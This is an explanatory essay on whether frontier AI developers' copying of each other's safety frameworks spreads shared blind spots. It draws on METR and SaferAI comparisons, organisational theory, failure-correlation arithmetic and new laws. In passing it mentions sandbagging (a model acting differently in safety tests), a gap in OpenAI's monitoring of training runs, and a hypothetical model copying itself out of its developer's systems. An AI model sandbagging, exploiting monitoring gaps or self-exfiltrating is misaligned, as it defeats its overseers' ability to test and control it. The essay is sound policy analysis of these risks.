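# Does copying safety frameworks across AI developers spread shared blind spots?

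## What safety frameworks are and when a shared gap raises risk

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. A developer here is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The policies cover large-scale harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems without human help. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

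METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

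METR's comparison shows that the frameworks resemble one another, in places closely. This could lower risk, because a developer with a weak policy can adopt the better parts of a rival's. It could also produce a shared blind spot, meaning a danger or a flaw in a safeguard that several organisations miss at the same time. Which effect is larger depends on what the developers share, why they share it, and whether a disaster needs one failure or many.

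### The parts of a framework, and one threshold at work

METR lists nine parts that recur across the policies. The central one is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Developers check whether a model has reached a threshold by running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Two parts cover how to draw out a model's full ability in these tests, so that the results do not understate it, and when and how often to test. Four more cover what follows from a bad result: security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), limits on what users can get the model to do, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. The last two are oversight and revision of the policy itself.

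OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is a good example because the whole sequence is on record. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities, with two thresholds, High and Critical. Models at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, while those at the Critical level must have them during development.

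A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that defenders do not yet know about) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. Nobody had shown that Astra did meet it, but under the framework the doubt was enough reason to act.

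OpenAI then tightened the conditions for work on Astra, with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. It also set automated monitors to read the model's written reasoning and trigger a security response to risky actions. It stopped internal work that did not yet meet the new standard. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model runs being monitored. The company later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* described it as the company's first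 model to reach the Critical level.

Each of these steps can fail. The list of areas may omit a danger, the evaluation may understate what the model can do, or the safeguard may not hold. That August, OpenAI found a gap in its own monitoring, which had concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. OpenAI widened the monitoring and concluded that it needed an approach beyond the current framework.

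### Three things a developer can copy

Wording is the part of a safety framework that is easiest to copy and easiest to spot when copied, but it probably matters least. Two developers might both promise stronger safeguards once a model can "significantly help" a person with basic technical training to make a weapon. One might test for this by watching novices attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help, while the other might use a written quiz. Their chances of missing the danger would be quite different despite the shared wording.

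Categories of danger matter more. If a danger is not on the list, it gets no threshold, and so the framework requires no evaluation and no safeguard for it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes harmful manipulation, the large-scale misuse of a model's ability to manipulate people. OpenAI's three tracked areas do not. If every developer had adopted OpenAI's list, no framework would require anyone to test for it. (Developers might still do so for other reasons.)

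Developers can also share tests and the suppliers of those tests. Anthropic, for instance, has tested a model on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark for biology research that any developer can use, and has also run trials with novices. If five developers relied on one such benchmark and it had a flaw, the flaw would be a common cause, meaning a single source that makes several organisations fail together. This could happen even if their policies had no sentence in common, so comparing only the texts would not reveal it.

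Research on other organisations suggests that similar written policies are a poor guide to similar practice. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews four decades of this research. One study found that American schools were more alike at the higher levels of administration than at the lower levels, closer to the teaching. Another found that British public bodies complied to a high degree with the pressures on them but converged much less on a common practice. Organisations also "decouple", adopting a policy but working as before. Among large firms that announced long-term pay plans for their chief executives, late adopters were less likely than early ones to put the plans into effect. By analogy, a developer that publishes a similar safety framework late may put less of it into practice than the developer that wrote the original.

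### Why organisations grow alike

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell published the best-known account of this process in 1983, and it reappeared as *The Iron Cage Revisited* (2000). They called the process isomorphism and began from the paradox that once a set of organisations has formed a recognisable field, people who act rationally to change their own organisations make them more and more similar.

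DiMaggio and Powell distinguished three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation, usually a state that makes a law, but sometimes a large customer that demands a certificate. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who do not know what works imitate peers who seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members are trained alike and carry the same idea of proper practice between employers. All three could plausibly affect AI developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds. A developer that is unsure how to measure a danger can read what its rivals have published. Specialists in AI risk may move between companies or advise several of them.

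None of these pressures depends on whether the practice works. An organisation gains legitimacy, the acceptance of regulators and the public, when it looks the way people expect such an organisation to look, so organisations can grow alike without growing more effective. DiMaggio and Powell did not say that copied practices are bad, and a good practice can spread through a law or a profession as easily as a useless one. Agreement among safety frameworks is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they are right.

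Researchers studying this theory have mostly looked at how practices spread and have seldom checked whether organisations end up alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson concluded that, after three decades of work, it was still hard to tell how well the evidence supported the theory. One meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, found that all three pressures make organisations more alike. But the programmes of American colleges became less alike as the field matured, because the colleges were competing for students. AI developers also compete, though it is not obvious that they compete on the content of their safety policies.

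*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, a study of copying between organisations, found three kinds of imitation that occurred independently: copying what many others do, copying organisations with certain traits, and copying what has turned out well for others. Uncertainty strengthened the first kind and, in part, the second, but not the third, which appeared only where outcomes were highly visible. Safety frameworks exist to prevent rare catastrophes, so developers seldom see outcomes that show whose framework works. If the finding carries over to AI, developers who copy each other will tend to copy what is common, and the result may not be an improvement.

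### Four explanations for the same gap

If most of a dozen frameworks have the same gap, there are at least four possible explanations, only one of which is that the developers copied each other. These explanations call for different remedies.

If one developer copied another, the gap should appear first in one framework and later in the others, along with accidental features such as an odd phrase, an out-of-date reference or a wrong figure. These accidents are the best evidence of copying, because neither a commercial motive nor a technical difficulty would lead two developers to make the same mistake.

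Or the developers may all have drawn on one source. Google cites several sources in the first footnote of its framework: a British government paper, METR's list of developers' safety policies, pages from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the publications of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The footnote shows that Google's staff knew of these texts, but not which ideas came from which text. If a single source explains the gap, that source should have the gap too, each framework should resemble the source more than it resembles the other frameworks, and developers who never used the source should mostly not have the gap. A correction to the source should then show up in many frameworks.

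A common incentive would leave different evidence. Safeguards cost money and delay releases, so each developer may leave out the same thing for the same reason, without having read anyone else's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this as a collective action problem, because if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company therefore now separates its unconditional commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. If incentives are the cause, the same gap should appear in policies that are worded differently, and it should appear where closing it would be most expensive. We would also expect people with no commercial stake to recommend closing the gap, and a law that imposed the same cost on every developer to eliminate it.

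Finally, the problem may be unsolved. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and Google describes the science of AI risk assessment as still developing. Such statements are weak evidence, because a company that saves money by leaving a gap has an incentive to call the problem hard. The evidence would be better if academics and government institutes, who do not bear the cost, could not solve it either, or if the gap closed across the industry soon after someone published a method, without a law requiring it.

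The explanations can overlap. An unsolved problem creates uncertainty, and DiMaggio and Powell argue that uncertainty makes organisations imitate each other. It is still worth trying to separate the explanations, because they call for different remedies. If developers wrote their frameworks without consulting each other or a common text, that would deal with gaps that come from copying or from a single source. It would do little about gaps that come from a common incentive or from a problem that is hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee showed, in a model of separately written software, that independent authors tend to fail together on the hardest cases.

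### When correlation helps and when it hurts

A shared gap is sometimes worse than several different gaps, and sometimes better. For example, suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of missing a certain danger.

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one misses it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and the chance that all five miss it is 0.001% (0.1⁵), or one in 100,000. If their failures are perfectly correlated because they all use the same test, they all catch the danger or all miss it, so both chances are 10%. The average number of developers who miss the danger is one half in both cases, so correlation changes only how the misses are distributed.

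Whether the change reduces risk depends on how many developers must fail to cause a disaster. Sometimes one is enough. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it, even if the other four are well guarded. Google similarly says that some of its own safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". In these cases, the relevant risk is the chance that at least one developer fails, which correlation lowers from 41% to 10%.

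In other situations, one developer's success protects everyone. If one developer discovers that models have acquired a dangerous new ability and announces it, governments and rival developers can respond. The risk then depends on the chance that every developer misses the ability, which correlation raises from 0.001% to 10%, a factor of 10,000.

Even imperfect correlation can do most of this damage. Suppose the developers share a common cause only one time in a hundred and are otherwise independent. The chance that at least one of them misses the danger stays at about 41%, but the chance that all of them miss it rises a hundredfold, to 0.1%. When people rely on at least one developer to notice the danger, even a small overlap between the tests accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk.

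The comparison so far understates the case for copying because it assumes that copying leaves quality unchanged. The usual argument for a common framework is that it would be better than what most developers would write alone. Suppose, then, that each of five independent frameworks misses the danger 20% of the time, and that one common framework, drawing on everyone's best ideas, misses it 10% of the time.

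| Arrangement | At least one developer misses the danger | All five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent frameworks, 10% each | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five independent frameworks, 20% each | 67% | 0.03% |
| One common framework, 10% | 10% | 10% |

Where one failure is enough for disaster, the common framework is much safer, with a 10% chance of disaster against 67%. Even if it missed the danger 40% of the time, it would be slightly safer than five independent frameworks that each miss it 10% of the time. Where one success is enough to protect everyone, the improvement in quality hardly matters. To match five independent frameworks that each miss the danger 20% of the time, a common one could miss it only once in 3,125 times. Writers on bank regulation call a related tension the regulator's dilemma. Measures that make each bank safer can also make the banks more alike, and so more likely to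 fail together.

### What the sum leaves out

The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The assumption that copying halves the error rate is also optimistic, because research on imitation gives it little support. If developers copy common practices rather than effective ones, the shared framework might be no better than the average of the separate ones.

The sum also counts every miss equally. If five developers fail at once, the harm may be more than five times that of one failure, because no developer is left with a working safeguard or staff who understand the problem. An attacker who finds a way around a shared safeguard can use the same method against every developer that has installed it. Both are reasons to avoid correlated failures, even where a single failure is enough to do serious damage.

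The sum's largest omission is that people learn from differences. It fixes each developer's chance of a miss at the start and assumes that nobody discovers it. In practice, if one developer's test raises an alarm and four other developers' tests do not, somebody will ask why, and the four may discover that their tests were wrong. This is the main benefit of local experimentation, in which different organisations try different methods and compare the results.

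In the case where one failure is enough for disaster, five independent developers who each have a 10% chance of missing the danger will be split about 41% of the time, with some catching it and others missing it. Those who catch it could then warn the rest, with some chance that the warning gets through in time and persuades everyone who missed the danger. If that chance is above about 76%, the independent developers do better than they would with a common framework that also misses the danger 10% of the time, even though this case was supposed to favour correlation. If the common framework misses it only 5% of the time, the chance would have to exceed about 88%.

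Those figures are hard to reach, because a warning has to be public or at least reach competitors, it has to be specific enough to act on, and the developers who receive it have to accept a burden they hadn't planned for. OpenAI did publish its concern about Astra a day after reaching its conclusion, citing openness towards the safety and security communities as a reason. With a single common test, though, developers would have no such disagreement to learn from. If the test were flawed, all five would get the same reassuring result, and none would have a reason to check again.

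## How alike the frameworks are and how they became so

The calculations above compared five independent frameworks with one common framework, and the real frameworks fall in between. They follow much the same outline, name many of the same dangers, and share a few phrases almost word for word. But their thresholds differ enough that two developers could test the same model and disagree about whether it had become dangerous.

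### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic issued its first safety policy on 19 September 2023. Most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Google DeepMind released version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024, according to its *Frontier Safety*.

That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks. Only three of them had a detailed policy when METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024. Four more companies signed later. By late 2025, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices.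 The other six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing.

More than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The companies that published that year had publicly promised to write a framework and had at least three finished examples to read, conditions that favor imitation.

After February 2026, GovAI gave the same total of twelve, including Anthropic. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese framework that this count leaves out. The non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published it in July 2025 as an example for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, terms that no American developer uses for its thresholds. But one of the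 biology benchmarks it prescribes is LAB-Bench, which Anthropic has also used. A Chinese developer that adopted the framework would therefore share a test with Anthropic, and perhaps the test's flaws.

The three oldest frameworks have also kept changing. Anthropic has issued nine versions, and version 3.4, in force since July 2026, was still the newest on its policy page in early December. Google's version 3.1 dates from April 2026 and was still the newest in late September, as Rijo reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. It still applied the existing one to Astra on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and four weeks later it was still working on a framework for its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. METR's latest comparison, from December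 2025, describes some texts that developers have since replaced.

### What METR's comparison found

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which of the twelve frameworks contain each of METR's nine elements. The companies whose frameworks lack at least one element include Naver, a South Korean internet company; Cohere, which sells AI to businesses; and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models.

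| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
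| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

METR looked for nine elements in each of 12 frameworks and found 89 of a possible 108. Six frameworks have all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. The frameworks of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA account for 13 of the 19 missing elements.

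These counts somewhat overstate the likeness. METR derived its elements from what the first three frameworks had in common, so those three necessarily have all of them. The later nine have 62 of a possible 81 entries, or about three quarters. The list also omits any good idea that only a later developer had, and its entries are coarse. A developer gets the same credit for committing to a testing schedule whether it tests often or rarely, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the frequency of evaluations as one of the points on which frameworks differ.

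Simple copying doesn't explain what some later frameworks leave out, though. Every framework promises safeguards, some form of oversight and future revision, all of which leave a developer a good deal of freedom. Fewer promise to draw out a model's full ability in tests or to halt development, and either promise could delay a product. All three early frameworks include these more demanding promises, so later developers could have copied them. A shared incentive might explain the omissions, as might the lower ability of some of these companies' models.

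The frameworks also overlap in the dangers they cover. In METR's table, eleven of the twelve frameworks, all except Cohere's, cover biological or chemical weapons. Ten cover cyberattacks as a category, and Cohere's covers malware. Six cover automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of other models. Only Google and NVIDIA list manipulation, and only Google, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

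A developer may know about a danger that is missing from that table. OpenAI has a separate group of "research categories" for abilities that it cannot yet measure well enough or that do not cause harm directly. They include a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently in a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI's framework sets no thresholds for these dangers.

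### Where the frameworks differ

METR stresses that each policy is unique. Cohere and NVIDIA focus on risks in particular uses of AI as well as on catastrophes. Cohere's list consists of malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code, which most of the other frameworks leave out. This is evidence against the idea that all twelve frameworks are copies of one original.

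xAI and Magic rely more on numbers than the others do. xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. It also requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. One of Magic's cyber thresholds is a tenfold fall in the cost, to a malicious expert, of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Numbers like these make it easier for an outsider to tell whether a developer kept its promise. They also tie the decision to one test, which may be a bad one. Most of the other frameworks describe an ability in words and leave the developer to judge whether a model has it.

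Google's framework has two unusual features. One is a threshold for manipulation, which Google calls exploratory, covering models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The other, added in April 2026, is a set of "tracked" levels below some of its main thresholds, for harm that is significant but not severe. A developer with an extra tier like this might notice a growing danger earlier than one with a single threshold.

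*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. It concluded that frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology, processes and implementation. For example, Anthropic gives responsibility for decisions to one Responsible Scaling Officer, while OpenAI uses a Safety Advisory Group.

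Ziosi and colleagues mainly compared the frameworks with international standards for risk management, such as ISO 31000, which organisations in many industries use. This is a better way to look for shared blind spots than METR's, because the standards come from outside the AI industry. They found that the frameworks often leave implicit what counts as a risk, why a threshold is set where it is, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most also include little about whether the people responsible will have enough resources. If five developers never explain their choice of threshold, an outsider can't easily tell whether they all set it in the wrong place.

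The standards also have weaknesses. They are often abstract, they were not written with frontier AI in mind, and ISO reviews them only every five years. The frameworks include some things the general standards lack, such as capability thresholds and, at some developers, third-party testing. Developers could also learn a good deal from each other. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calculated that a company adopting all of its peers' leading practices would score 51%, almost three times the median.

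### Three thresholds for biological weapons

All three early frameworks have a threshold for models that help people make biological weapons. The table compares Anthropic's current threshold for known types of weapon, OpenAI's High threshold, and Google's main threshold.

| Developer | Whom the model helps | Compared with | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | No stated baseline | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
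| OpenAI | Anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the amateur weapon-makers they are worried about in nearly the same words. The wording is too ordinary to prove copying, since anyone writing about such people would need something similar. Google also considers models that give weak actors abilities they would otherwise lack, but it measures weakness by resources rather than training.

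These differences could change a decision. A model that is useful to a trained virologist working alone with little money, but useless to a beginner, might reach Google's threshold and neither of the other two. A model that could help a beginner grow a known pathogen but not release it might reach OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's, which requires both steps. As in the earlier calculation, this variety makes it less likely that all three developers will miss a danger, but more likely that at least one will.

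Developers also measure their models against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so improvements in other AI products do not raise its threshold. Amazon's threshold requires a model to provide help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so it could rise as public tools improve. Some developers also let themselves weaken safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes.

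### Imitation and shared advice

The order of publication suggests that later developers imitated earlier ones. Anthropic says the same in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of its own. Anthropic is describing its own influence here, and Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's. Still, the first policy probably made the second and third easier to write.

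But developers had more than one original to copy. METR had already proposed the concept, and the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. A developer could have taken most of the standard outline from that guidance without reading a competitor's policy.

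Wording is better evidence, and Microsoft's framework provides the clearest matches. Its High threshold for cyberattacks gives the examples "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" and "developing complex malware". Anthropic's description of dangerous cyber operations includes the same two examples, in the same words and order. Microsoft's Critical threshold for weapons concerns an expert's ability to "develop a highly dangerous novel threat", and OpenAI's Critical threshold contains the same phrase.

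Microsoft had no framework when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones, so any borrowing was probably by Microsoft. That is not certain, because METR quotes later versions of both texts and an adviser or an unpublished draft could have supplied the phrases to all three companies. A shared error, such as the same wrong figure in two documents, would settle the question, but the matches include none.

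Professional advice is the normative route to similarity, and METR is the most visible adviser. Besides comparing the policies, METR has written example frameworks and offers to support developers who are exploring policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written as if by an imaginary developer, with gaps in square brackets for a real developer to fill. It is in the public domain, so anyone may copy it without asking. METR based it mainly on the European Union's code of practice, with its own *Common Elements* as a secondary source, and the draft repeats the code's definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk word for word.

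In August 2025, METR wrote that its draft did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. By November it had gone further, writing, "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art". METR also cautioned that the draft's safeguards might not be sufficient for the risk levels they were paired with, but a developer could copy the draft and leave these warnings out.

One passage in the November draft shows how this could produce a shared blind spot. It suggests running lighter evaluations at several points, including each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, and is followed by a bracketed instruction to justify the points chosen. A hurried developer could keep the doubling rule and write the justification afterwards. If several did, they would all be slow to notice an ability that emerged between two doublings. It is unclear how many developers, if any, have used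 the draft this way.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Google cites, has published a brief on the components of a framework. Outside specialists can also spread a common approach. xAI, for instance, developed its biology and chemistry benchmark with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Developers may pick up more from such specialists than from each other's published policies, because a specialist who works for several developers can bring the same test to each.

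### From company practice to law

Lawmakers have since turned a voluntary practice into a duty. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, is optional, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Developers of the most capable models must show that they comply with the Act, either by following the Code or in some other way. Signatories commit to a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. They also commit to estimating when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

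The Code also names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR found manipulation in only two of twelve frameworks, so coercive pressure could fill a gap here that most developers left. This is probably the best argument for common rules in this part of the evidence.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control, but not manipulation as such. Developers must describe their thresholds but can choose where to set them, which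 leaves room to experiment. But they must also describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so a practice that spread by imitation can gain legal weight because it is common.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has much the same central duty as California's law. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, large developers must publish and implement a framework, "describe in detail" how they will evaluate models for catastrophic risk from misuse or loss of control, and outline their safeguards. The reporting rules differ, with New York giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California giving them 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both states require a published framework and use "catastrophic risk" as the central term, but this does not show that New York's drafters copied California's text.

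Sources disagree about how the laws came to resemble the frameworks. Zhang and colleagues write that jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic risks and how to manage them. Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary policies, including its own, helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code, and GovAI takes a similar view. Anthropic's account is more convincing for Europe and the American states, because the companies' policies came first and the laws require the same kind of document. If so, the agreement between the laws and the frameworks is not independent evidence that either is right, and lawmakers may have adopted the developers' omissions along with their ideas.

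The laws now influence the developers in turn. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The timing suggests that the laws had some effect. Google's framework cites a page on how Anthropic complies with SB 53, a law that also applies to Google. Google's staff were therefore under coercive pressure from the law and mimetic pressure from a competitor's response to it.

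New similarities between developers may appear outside their best-known safety policies. Anthropic, for example, keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents that address legal requirements. Two companies that do this could have quite different safety policies but nearly identical compliance documents.

### How much of the likeness is copying

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much text the frameworks share. To make a useful one, researchers would compare dated versions to find out who wrote a phrase first, set aside language that came from METR, the British guidance or the laws, and then look for shared mistakes in what remained.

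Without such a study, there is little evidence of copying. METR openly reused the European code in its example, and Google lists the texts that informed its framework. The matches in Microsoft's policy are probably borrowed. But the common outline could have come from several places, and anyone who asked biologists and security experts what to fear from AI would probably have listed weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the similarities that METR counted are in the outline or the list of risks.

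A developer that copies a phrase from another's policy can also miss a definition added later. Anthropic's earlier policy had a threshold for models that cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and Magic's policy has almost the same phrase, with "compute" added. Anthropic has since defined dramatic acceleration as at least a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. Magic may have borrowed the phrase from Anthropic, but its policy, as METR quotes it, has no such definition.

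## The gaps and the escape clause that many frameworks share

METR's list of common elements could not reveal what every developer had left out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) compared all twelve frameworks with a standard from outside the AI industry. The work was done at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. Several frameworks also share an escape clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them.

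### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The standard consists of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (reducing them to an acceptable level) and governing the whole process. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving 780 scores in total. A framework got 0% if it did not mention the matter and 50% if it covered the matter moderately well but with important gaps. Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones such as "we will".

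Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that was scored, version 2.2 from May 2025.

The scores look worse than they are because the researchers deliberately chose an ambitious standard that older industries took decades to reach. They also scored documents rather than practice, so a developer with careful staff and a terse policy would score badly, while one that broke its promises could score well. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The criteria also don't test quality, so a developer gets credit for having a capability threshold even if it is too high to catch anything.

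Scoring also took judgement. One researcher initially scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can see where they disagree. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

The ranking of individual developers is therefore shaky. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A weakness that appears in nearly all twelve frameworks is firmer evidence, because it does not depend on any one developer's score.

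### Three weaknesses in almost every framework

Nine of the twelve developers scored 0% on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. One way to look for such risks is open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. Most developers watch two to four familiar areas, such as weapons and cyberattacks. If a new danger lies outside those areas, developers who started from nearly the same list will tend to all miss it.

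Meta is a partial exception because it holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and then designs tests for them. The researchers counted this under a different criterion, on finding new risks after a model's release, and gave Meta 50% because its policy had no timetable. OpenAI promised more in its first framework than it does now. It included a "dedicated workstream" for new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

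The second weakness concerns risk tolerance, the most risk that a developer is willing to accept. Ideally, a developer would state the highest probability it would accept for a harm of a given size. All twelve scored below 25% on this measure, with Meta highest at 22%. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI uses a much lower figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and states no tolerance for loss of control. Two developers that promise to keep risk "acceptable" can mean very different things if they don't state a tolerance.

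The third weakness was in measures against loss of control, where the median score was 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, for listing properties that a safe model should have, although it did not turn them into measurable thresholds. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" for safety but gave no plan for it, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". Developers were much more specific about protecting their models from theft. Amazon scored 74% on that criterion, with nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses.

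### What copying could fix

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a developer would score if it adopted the best practice found at any company on each criterion. In the revised study, that score was 54%, three times the median. This is a strong argument for copying, since a typical developer could greatly improve its framework without inventing anything.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score with every best practice already in use |
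|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Copying could improve governance the most. Risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors have a long history in banking and nuclear power, and developers could adopt them now. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has an adoption problem, while risk analysis may have an innovation problem because the methods do not yet exist. Copying can only help with an adoption problem. If all twelve developers adopted every best practice in the study, their frameworks would be much better, but none would score above 10% on looking for unlisted risks, because no developer has a good practice for the others to copy.

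The study also gives a reason to keep frameworks varied. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). For example, NVIDIA scored highest on emergency procedures, which include regular safety drills, and Microsoft scored highest on internal audit. If every company had copied only those five, the industry would have lost the best available version of about a quarter of the practices.

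Some of those top scores may be weak evidence, though, because a company with less capable models faces less pressure to carry out its promises and so can more easily make ambitious ones. G42's high marks, such as 90% for its risk committee, are weaker evidence still, because SaferAI helped write the company's framework.

### What happens after prevention fails

Most of SaferAI's criteria concern what a single developer does to prevent a disaster. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers have neglected what they would do together if prevention failed. A framework sets triggers for the developer's own safeguards, but other developers, governments and data centre operators cannot tell from it how that developer would act in a crisis. If a model copied itself out of its developer's systems but then failed to improve itself, everyone would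 be unsure how dangerous it was, and the organisations that had to respond might be discussing the situation with each other for the first time.

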